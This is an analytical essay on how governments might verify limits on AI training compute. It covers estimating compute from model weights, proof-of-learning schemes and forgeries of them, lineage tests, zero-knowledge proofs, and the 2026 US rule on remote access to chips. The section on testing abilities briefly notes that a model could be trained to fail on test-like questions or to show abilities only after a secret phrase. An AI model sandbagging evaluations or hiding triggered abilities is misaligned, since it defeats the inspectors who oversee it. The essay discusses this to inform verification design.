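Distillation makes the file an even worse guide to training compute, because training and running the teacher don't add any parameters to the student's file. If a teacher with 2 trillion parameters scores every token in a student's 15-trillion-token training set, the scoring alone takes $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is more than the $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ needed to train a 400-billion-parameter student, and it doesn't include training the teacher.

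### Working back from the model's performance

Inspectors might try to infer how much a model was trained from how well it predicts text. More training usually lowers the model's prediction error, called the loss, so a lower loss suggests that the model was trained on more tokens.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published enough measurements to try this on a small model. They measured the loss on text the model hadn't trained on, and found that it fell roughly as

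$$L \approx 3.44\,T^{-0.05}$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens in billions. An inspector who knew this curve could turn it round:

$$T \approx \left(\frac{3.44}{L}\right)^{20}$$

The twentieth power makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors. Near the end of the run, the measured loss was 2.58, which gives an estimate of about 315 billion tokens, although the true number was 400 billion. The team also trained a version of the model in a different number format, and the two versions' final training losses differed by about 0.2. An error of that size in the formula's loss would change the estimate by a factor of four or five.

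This result comes from a curve fitted to the same model. Inspectors of a secret model would have to use a curve from another developer, whose data and methods might be better or worse. A developer with better methods would appear to have trained for longer than it had, and might be falsely accused.

### What researchers have recovered from weights

Training leaves traces in the weights, and researchers have recovered some information from them. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) came closest to what the inspectors need in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, where they worked out how many images had been used to fine-tune an image generator. The models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Smaller data sets tended to produce larger additions, probably because the model overfits more quickly to a few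 images.

The researchers fine-tuned models on data sets of known size, then matched each unknown model to the most similar known ones. When the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images, the method picked the right size 92 percent of the time, but it needed 75 known models for comparison. To do the same for a frontier model, inspectors would need a collection of frontier models trained with similar methods on known amounts of data. Each might take months to train, and many would themselves break the limit.

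Other work estimates the mix of training data rather than the amount. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the share of each category of text in a fine-tuning set. They blended the original and fine-tuned weights to imitate the missing checkpoints, then tested which categories would have moved the weights in the direction they actually went. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, the estimated shares were off by an average of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a guess that all shares were equal. For GPT-2 the error was about 0.10. The method needs the original model and samples from the source of the data. Because it estimates only shares, it can't distinguish a data set of 15 trillion tokens from one of 60 trillion with the same mix.

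*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Its method searches public text for documents that would have a similar effect. In one test, a news classifier trained on the chosen documents reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly chosen documents and a benchmark of 88 percent. The method is useful to someone who wants a substitute for the training data, but it can succeed without finding any of the documents the developer used.

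Inspectors could also use "membership inference" to look for signs that a model was trained on a particular document. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), this cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a record was in the training data, particularly for large models. Inspectors could instead ask a language model to interpret the weights, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that the language model might name the right data set based on which public data sets are popular, rather than on the weights.

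None of these methods comes close to estimating the training compute of a frontier model. A better method may be invented, but an agreement signed today couldn't rely on it. Nobody has proved that the information is absent from the weights, and *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even simple regressions can partly recover, from weights alone, the measurements that distinguish one phase of training from another.

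### Whether compute measures capability

Governments limit training compute mainly because they worry about what the resulting models can do. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that progress in AI had "resulted partly from dramatic increases" in computing power and training data. Much of the remaining progress comes from better methods, which let developers get the same capability from fewer operations.

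DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to rival OpenAI's o1, came out five days after BIS published the rule. It was built on V3, so most of its training probably took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the $10^{26}$ threshold. BIS had set the threshold for the next generation of models, so R1 isn't evidence that it missed a model it meant to control. If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, as US officials alleged, some of the computation behind R1 also ran on OpenAI's chips. Still, R1 is an example of how capable a model can be far below the threshold.

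*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies two trends that weaken any fixed limit. Better algorithms let developers do more with small amounts of computing power, and distributed training lets them combine several small clusters for one large run. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two. A government could lower its limit at the same pace, but it would then apply to more and more companies, and eventually to universities.

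One great advantage of compute is that it can be measured before the model exists. A developer knows roughly how many operations it has planned, and an inspector who can see the chips can check the plan against them. This makes compute a reasonable measure for monitoring activity. It is a poor measure for an inspector who has only the finished file, because training compute is hard to estimate from the file, and the inspector could learn about capability by testing it directly.

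### Testing abilities directly

If inspectors have the model, they could ask it to find software vulnerabilities or plan a dangerous experiment, and judge the results. These tests would catch a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute limit, or one distilled from a model that no longer exists. They would also clear a harmless model that exceeded the limit because its training was inefficient. Testing seems clearly better than counting training operations for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to export.

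A test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone else may get more out of it with better prompts, additional tools or further training, and inspectors can't try everything. A developer could also train its model to fail on questions that look like a test, or to show certain abilities only after a secret phrase. Inspectors who have the weights can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, which is a much stronger check than only sending it questions.

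The results can also be disputed, as happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5. Inspectors from a rival government would probably meet more resistance.

Developers may also refuse to hand over their weights. Cryptography could help, because a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to one set of weights, the auditor decides what to test, and the developer then proves how well those weights score while keeping them secret. For the operations the researchers tested, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

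This is promising for models that developers declare, but the proof covers the kind of score used in training, such as how well the model predicts a text. A model that predicts chemistry papers well may not be able to guide a beginner through an experiment. The developer also chooses which weights to commit to, and could choose a model weaker than its best.

Testing can't show whether the developer obeyed a limit on training, either. A poor model may come from an enormous run that went badly. If the governments want to limit what models can do, they should write that limit into the agreement and accept that they will find out whether a model exceeds it only after training.

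### Proof-of-learning

The other approach is for developers to keep records that inspectors can check against the finished model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed an early version. They began from the problem that a developer who publishes final weights has no way to prove that they came from its own training run. Their method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used at each step, along with the settings.
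2. An inspector later chooses some of the intervals between saved checkpoints.
3. The inspector loads the weights from the start of an interval and repeats the training steps.
4. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer saved at the end of the interval.

If the repeated weights are $W'$ and the saved ones are $W$, the inspector accepts the interval when

$$d(W', W) < \delta$$

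where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference. Some difference is normal, because two computers that run the same training steps rarely get exactly the same result.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the original team, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forged records could pass with much less work. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training works. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) also points out that a match shows only that a step was plausible, not that it happened. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed both the method's security and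 its use on large models as unsolved.

Jia and colleagues also designed proof-of-learning for a developer who wants to prove that it did a lot of work, for example to show that a stolen model is its own. A developer that breaks the agreement's compute limit wants to make it look as if it did less work than it did. If it has enough compute for an illegal run, it probably also has enough to forge the records of a smaller one, so the compute needed for forgery offers little protection.

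### Snapshots and proof-of-training-data

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to limits on training. In his design, software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chips' memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. When inspectors retrieve a snapshot, they ask for the matching record, and a snapshot without one points to an undeclared run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips that lack the software.

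This would solve the problem of the deleted model, because the developer doesn't control the snapshot. The design is also meant to keep the developer's data and methods confidential. But the plan still had several unsolved technical problems, and it would work only on chips that inspectors know about.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, in which a developer convinces an inspector that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights. If that works, the inspector can count the tokens in the data and estimate how many operations the training used.

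The developer first commits to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. This prevents the developer from trying many seeds and picking one that suits a false account. The inspector also relies on a model doing unusually well, for a short time, on text it has just seen. If the developer says it used a certain batch shortly before saving a checkpoint, the claim is suspicious unless the model at that checkpoint does better on that batch than on similar text from later in training.

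Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every known attack on proof-of-learning. But a model that has seen all the declared data will pass their test even if the developer secretly added more, which is how a developer would exceed a compute limit. Liu and Sharma (2026) ran the test for comparison in *Training Witnesses* and found that it could not reliably detect added data.

### The 2026 successors

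Liu and Sharma's own system records every update as it happens. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and of the data it used. The system signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they produce the recorded results.

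Checking so few can be enough. If a developer falsifies $m$ updates and the system repeats each with probability $p$, the chance that none of the false ones is among those repeated is

$$(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.01$, a developer would escape detection about 90 percent of the time if it falsified ten updates, but less than 1 percent of the time if it falsified 500. This suits a compute limit well, because a developer would have to falsify thousands of updates to hide a large amount of training. Detection would be less likely if it slipped only a few harmful examples into the data, though these might still do damage.

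The system added up to 19 percent to training time in tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. That is a small increase, but the largest of these models is 200 times smaller than the one in the example above. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, their main application, but it is much less safe for a laboratory backed by a state intelligence service.

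Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for tolerance when comparing weights. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, which means the same training recipe gives slightly different weights on different machines. Gensyn fixed the order of every operation, so an auditor can repeat any step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. Because the whole run had about 81,000 steps, the company expects many auditors to share the work.

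This method made training take about five times as long as usual. At that rate, a 145-day frontier run would take about two years on the same chips. Gensyn also published all the training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which a commercial laboratory would be very reluctant to share even in confidence. By the $6ND$ estimate, Open-1B took about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The limit in the agreement is nearly 40,000 times higher.

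Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify every training step without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update and combine the proofs into a single certificate for the run. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than the use of a model, because it is long, partly random and far more complex. Liang and colleagues say that proofs of full training take too much computation to be practical for large language models. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that took a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each update to a 400-billion-parameter model would take up to 11 hours.

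### Tests of lineage

Inspectors can tell without any records whether a model descends from another model they have. A developer starts training from random weights, and some of their pattern survives training and even later fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this pattern to test whether two models began from separate random weights. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They still worked when one of the models had been heavily fine-tuned. A second version of the test is designed to detect copies that a developer has tried to disguise by rearranging the weights or changing the architecture.

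This would be strong evidence in a case of theft, and it could help a little with a compute limit. If a model descends from one that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, its total training compute must be at least that much, though the test wouldn't show how much the developer added afterwards. A distilled student that started from its own random weights would count as independent of its teacher.

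*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that doesn't need the suspect model's weights. A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts the Californian company's later training examples better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from the company's model, because an unrelated model would show no such pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

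The company needs a record of the order in which it used its training data, and it has good reason to keep one because it would be the victim of the theft. Most of the other methods rely on the developer's records, and a developer that is breaking a limit has a strong reason not to keep honest ones.

| Method | What the inspector needs besides the model | Record made during training? |
|---|---|---|
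| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights of the possible ancestor | No |
| Liang and colleagues | The developer's proof of a score | No |
| Salama and colleagues | Dozens of similar models with known training | No |
| Huang and colleagues | The original model and samples of likely data | No |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The ancestor's training data, in order | Yes, by the ancestor's developer |
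| Jia and colleagues | Checkpoints, data order and settings | Yes, by the developer under inspection |
| Choi and colleagues | Training data and a seed fixed in advance | Yes, by the developer under inspection |
| Shavit | Snapshots and matching training records | Yes, by the chips and the developer |
| Liu and Sharma | A signed entry for every update | Yes, by software on the developer's machines |
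| Donaghy and colleagues | All data, code and regular checkpoints | Yes, by the developer under inspection |

The methods that need no training record can identify a copy, measure a score or describe a fine-tuning set, but they can't show how many operations went into training a frontier model. The methods that might show this require someone to record the training as it happens, so an agreement that used them would already include some activity monitoring. Even a perfect record covers only one run, so a developer could keep one for a legal run and carry out an illegal run on other chips.

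### Whether the answer comes in time

Even if inspectors could read the number of operations from a finished file, they would have to wait for the developer to finish training. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the limit after about 145 days. If the developer plans to use three times as many operations as the limit allows, someone monitoring the chips could report the violation on day 145, but the model wouldn't be finished until about day 434. In the meantime, the developer could save a checkpoint every week and use the best one inside the laboratory.

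The prospect of late discovery can still deter a company with a lot to lose, but it is less of a deterrent to a government laboratory that wants the model for a single purpose and expects to achieve it before being discovered.

Timing is much less of a problem for an ordinary export licence, because the exporter already has a finished model and has to wait for permission before sending it. The licensing authority can use that time to test what the model can do and whether it was derived from someone else's. It doesn't need to know how many operations the training took unless the law makes the licensing decision depend on that number.

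## Controlling access to training compute

A government that wants to stop a training run, not just judge the model afterwards, has to act while the chips are running. BIS tried to do this in January 2025 by claiming control over the weights a run would produce, and in November 2026 by claiming control over the use of the chips.

### Training as an export of weights

Suppose a Chinese company that can't legally buy advanced chips rents 20,000 of them from a cloud provider in California and trains a model. The chips don't move, and the provider sends the customer nothing until training ends. Under BIS's older advice on rented computing power, renting out the chips isn't an export.

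The January 2025 rule dealt with this through ECCN 4E091. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, if a cloud provider trained a controlled model for a foreign customer, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume that the provider was exporting the weights to that customer without authorisation. BIS also made this situation number 28 on its list of red flags, the warning signs that an exporter should resolve before going ahead.

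The presumption was reasonable, since a customer who pays for a long training run normally wants the resulting model. It also let BIS restrict the run without claiming authority over computing as a service, because the violation was still the transfer of a file. But the presumption could apply only to weights covered by the control entry. It did not cover a run of $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations or a customer who rented chips only to run a model they already had.

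When BIS stopped enforcing the 2025 rule, the presumption also lost its practical effect. Chinese companies could rent chips in neighbouring countries, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips they could use abroad.

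The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered part of the gap with advice and licence conditions. In May 2025 it advised chip sellers to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A January 2026 licensing policy required applicants to list remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places, and the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

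The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the bureau collected public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides or will provide certain companies with access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and BIS adds it up over all the chips concerned. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including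 China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

BIS decides applications case by case, and exporters can't use licence exceptions. The headquarters test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin. It doesn't matter who owns the data centre, so an American cloud company's site in Ireland gets the same treatment as an Irish company's.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest.

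The control can also apply to chips that an operator already has. Suppose an Irish data centre imports 2,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to serve European banks. Nobody needs a licence under § 744.24. A year later, the operator rents 800 of them to the Dublin subsidiary of a Chinese company, giving it access to 12.7 million TPP. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it has to warn the recipient about this requirement, according to the National Law Review.

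The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the recipient plans to use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports that identify the parties, the products, the quantities and the TPP. These reports give BIS a running but supplier-reported record of some of the chips in the countries that worry it most.

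### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip seller rarely knows who rents a data centre's chips. BIS expects the seller to get enough information about how the data centre checks its customers to show that the seller didn't know of a prohibited use. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control, a requirement BIS included so that a Chinese company couldn't escape the rule through a spin-off. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

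The seller may also have to look beyond the data centre's customer, because the rule covers access provided *for* a covered company as well as *to* one. Holland & Knight point out that BIS applies the rule to a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model that a Chinese retailer has ordered. The chip seller needs a licence if it has reason to know about the order.

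The last of those three cases could be very broad. Read literally, it might cover a French developer that rents the same number of chips and sells a finished model to a bank in Shanghai. BIS may not have meant to control such sales, but a chip seller would want to know whether it did before shipping more chips.

These checks are good at finding customers who don't hide, but weaker against a Chinese developer that pays an apparently independent company to rent the chips and gives the data centre false papers. The presumption of knowledge gives the data centre and the chip seller a reason to ask questions, but neither has much reason to doubt a plausible answer, because the data centre earns money from the rental and the seller earns money from the data centre.

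### The exception for recommender systems

A covered company can use more than 12 million TPP without a licence if the computing serves only a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. WilmerHale note that systems designed or used to generate new content don't qualify. Anyone who relies on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

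A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent a large cluster in Europe to recommend products to customers, but not to generate advertisements. BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is probably true of most of them, but a company could use the same chips at other times to train a language model. Someone would have to monitor the workloads to know that the exception applies, and the rest of the control was designed to avoid such monitoring.

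### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Some data centres were already serving covered companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

An operator has to *obtain* the licence by then, so applying on time may not be enough if BIS takes more than a few weeks to decide. The operator's lawyer also can't easily tell what happens on day 91. WilmerHale observe that BIS doesn't say which prohibition the licence would lift or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the requirement, although BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold.

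### What 12 million TPP can train

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

$$989.5 \times 16 \approx 15{,}832$$

It takes 758 of these chips to exceed 12 million. The National Law Review's estimates for newer chips are lower because each one is more powerful.

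| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 2025 rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low". If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 758 of them draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size that BIS told sellers to look at in 2025.

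For training at the frontier, the threshold is certainly low. Training compute depends on the number of chips $n$, the peak speed of each chip $r$, the fraction $u$ of that speed that the developer achieves in practice, and the time $t$:

$$C = n \, r \, u \, t$$

With 758 H100s and a utilisation of 40 percent, the cluster performs about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. It would take

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

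or about 11 years, to reach the $10^{26}$ operations that BIS used as its threshold for weights. By then the model would be hopelessly out of date. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could finish in 145 days because it has 26 times the capacity.

Smaller projects look very different on the same 758 chips.

| Training project | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 on 200 billion tokens of another model's answers | $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 41 hours |
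| Training V3 from the beginning | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | about 4 months |
| A run at the 2025 threshold for weights | $10^{26}$ | about 11 years |

The 200 billion tokens in the first row are the rough estimate given earlier for all the exchanges Anthropic reported in September. A Chinese company could train on them over a weekend without renting enough chips to need a licence. The rule therefore seriously hinders a frontier run on rented chips, but it hinders a model like V3 only slightly and distillation hardly at all.

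A developer could also rent slightly less than 12 million TPP from each of several operators. If it managed to train one model across ten sites with 750 H100s each, it could reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 13 months. BIS could argue that this made the sites "linked", but ten unrelated operators might never learn of one another.

### Capacity is not training

The threshold is based on computing speed, while training compute is a total number of operations, so whether a customer exceeds the threshold can have little to do with what it trains. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week to run a customer-service chatbot would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, and the rule makes no obvious allowance for the short rental. Another Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold while training a model with almost $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more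 than two and a half times as many as V3 took.

Measuring capacity is reasonable because BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, since a military or intelligence service benefits from a model by using it. The people who apply the rule can also count chips, whereas only the customer can easily count operations.

The National Law Review points out that § 744.24 doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The Chinese company in California can therefore rent its 20,000 chips without a licence under this section, while the same rental in Ireland would need one. When the training run ends, the company can ordinarily download the weights too, because they are no longer on the control list. The 2025 presumption was aimed at this kind of customer. BIS may worry less about this gap than about the foreign ones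 because American authorities could visit a data centre in California, although the new section gives them no reason to do so.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips and other controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it "by an overwhelming majority", according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale report that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and then issued the November rule without it.

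This makes the control harder for BIS to defend, but not indefensible, because it applies mainly to chips, which BIS can plainly regulate. An ordinary end-use control lets BIS refuse a shipment because of how the recipient will use it. If BIS can refuse a chip to a weapons laboratory, it can probably refuse one to a data centre that will rent it to the laboratory. The law firm Wiley takes a similarly moderate view, concluding in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's earlier advice on cloud services without overturning it entirely.

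BIS has a weaker legal argument for controlling chips that are already abroad. Its definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, but the Irish operator could argue that it is still renting out computing power, as it did before. The 90-day provision is harder to defend because the operator may not have changed anything. Jones Day conclude that the United States now requires licences based on services provided with controlled items, which is close to what the unpassed bill was meant to allow.

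The sharpest disagreement is about what the rules already required. Since October 2023, § 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or the other covered places. In the November rule, BIS maintained that this requirement had always applied to a data centre abroad if a covered company was its exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the centre's total computing power. It told companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves.

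| H100s in the data centre | H100s used by a Chinese company | Covered by BIS's reading of the 2023 rule? | Above the 2026 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes, 60 percent | No |
| 1,500 | 800 | Yes, 53 percent | Yes |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | No, 40 percent | Yes |

In the first row, the site has 60 chips for a Chinese customer, far below the new threshold, but its supplier may still have broken a three-year-old rule.

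The best evidence against BIS's reading is its own statement in October 2023 that China might use rented computing to undermine the chip controls, and that BIS was still considering "a regulatory response". At the time of the 2025 rescission, the National Law Review took this as an admission that the controls didn't cover such rentals. BIS could reply that the statement was about the 2022 controls, and that the words "for an entity" were part of its response. But if those words had already prohibited such rentals, it would be odd for BIS to say it was still considering a response.

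Morrison Foerster call the claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The National Law Review is harsher, comparing BIS to someone who announces that he bought a new toaster years ago and nobody noticed. The rule's supporters don't help BIS's case much either. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising BIS for closing a loophole, but there was no loophole to close if the rentals had been illegal since 2023.

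A company that relied on the narrower reading now has to decide whether to report something it believed was lawful. It could challenge BIS's claim in court, with a fair chance of winning. But most data centres need more American chips, and BIS decides who gets them, so many companies will probably comply without finding out whether BIS was right.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the agencies, too, disagreed about whether to issue it.

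### Watching the training itself

An agreement to limit training would need closer monitoring than BIS's records of who rents the chips provide. Some monitoring methods are much closer to being ready for use than others.

A workload report is the easiest measure to introduce. The developer or cloud provider tells the government the planned size, chips and dates of any training run above a set number of operations. The European Union already has a similar rule. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching $10^{25}$ training operations, or of learning that it will. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs, but § 744.24 contains no such requirement.

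Someone has to be able to check a report on compute use, because its author may be dishonest. A cloud provider can partly check a customer's report without reading the customer's data. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange results constantly. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. The provider can see these patterns in power use and network traffic. This check is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which can look like serving customers. If the provider is also the developer, there is no independent observer unless the government supplies one.

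Governments can check reports against other records too. The Vanguard USA reported in November that Malaysia's trade minister wanted data centres to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, which at 1.4 kilowatts each should draw about 14 megawatts. If the site draws 28 megawatts, the government has a good reason to inspect it.

An inspector can learn a useful amount by counting chips. Even if a site ran 1,500 H100s nonstop at full speed on 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, it would need almost 13 months to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The inspector can therefore be sure, without seeing any code, that nobody at the site could have broken the limit in less than a year, whatever the workload. Counting is much less informative at a site with 100,000 chips, where an illegal run could be a small part of the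 total computation. There the inspector would need to see logs or sample the work.

Inspections of this kind can use existing technology, but they require consent. With the host government's cooperation, BIS can send officials to visit foreign recipients of American goods, and it can withhold future chips from a company that refuses. It has much less leverage over a site that runs on Chinese chips. Two rival governments would have to agree in advance on which buildings to open, how much notice to give and what inspectors could take away.

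The most ambitious option is to build the measurement into the chips. The simplest version checks only a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a key that never leaves the hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they wouldn't show who was renting a chip in a permitted location.

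A more advanced chip could count its own operations, or sign a record of the program it is running. Some current AI chips can already prove which software they started with, a function that cloud customers use to check that nobody has tampered with a server. Proving how many operations went into a particular model would be much harder. The counter would have to distinguish training from other work, produce a trustworthy total with the counters on thousands of other chips, and resist an owner who can take the hardware apart. If such counters worked, Shavit's snapshots of the weights would help to connect the count with a model.

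*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to chips, and methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Governments could use the devices without waiting for a new generation of chips or trusting the chipmaker. But when the study appeared in 2025, many of these technologies either didn't exist or hadn't been tested against a determined opponent. A government that wanted to start in 2026 would have to rely on chip records, reports, power data, visits and informants.

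### Comparing the two kinds of monitoring

The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that artifact monitors can examine declared models and any suspect model they obtain. The second is that activity monitors know about most large data centres and can see enough of the workloads there to recognise a big training run. This second assumption goes well beyond what § 744.24 provides.

| Case | Artifact monitoring | Activity monitoring |
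|---|---|---|
| A secret run kept in-house | Misses it unless the model leaks | Catches a large run in a known data centre; may miss one in an undeclared data centre |
| A stolen copy | Can identify it from its weights, if inspectors obtain them | Usually misses it, because copying needs no training |
| A distilled model | Can test what it does, but may be unable to prove where it came from | Can see a large student run, but not the source of its data; may miss a small run |
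| A modified open model | Can often identify the original, but not how much training the developer added | Catches only heavy additional training |
| Training split across sites | Can't tell, because the finished file doesn't show where the training took place | Catches it if inspectors combine records from all the sites |
| Remote use | Misses use of a model that stays with its provider | Catches it if the provider keeps records and knows who the customer really is |
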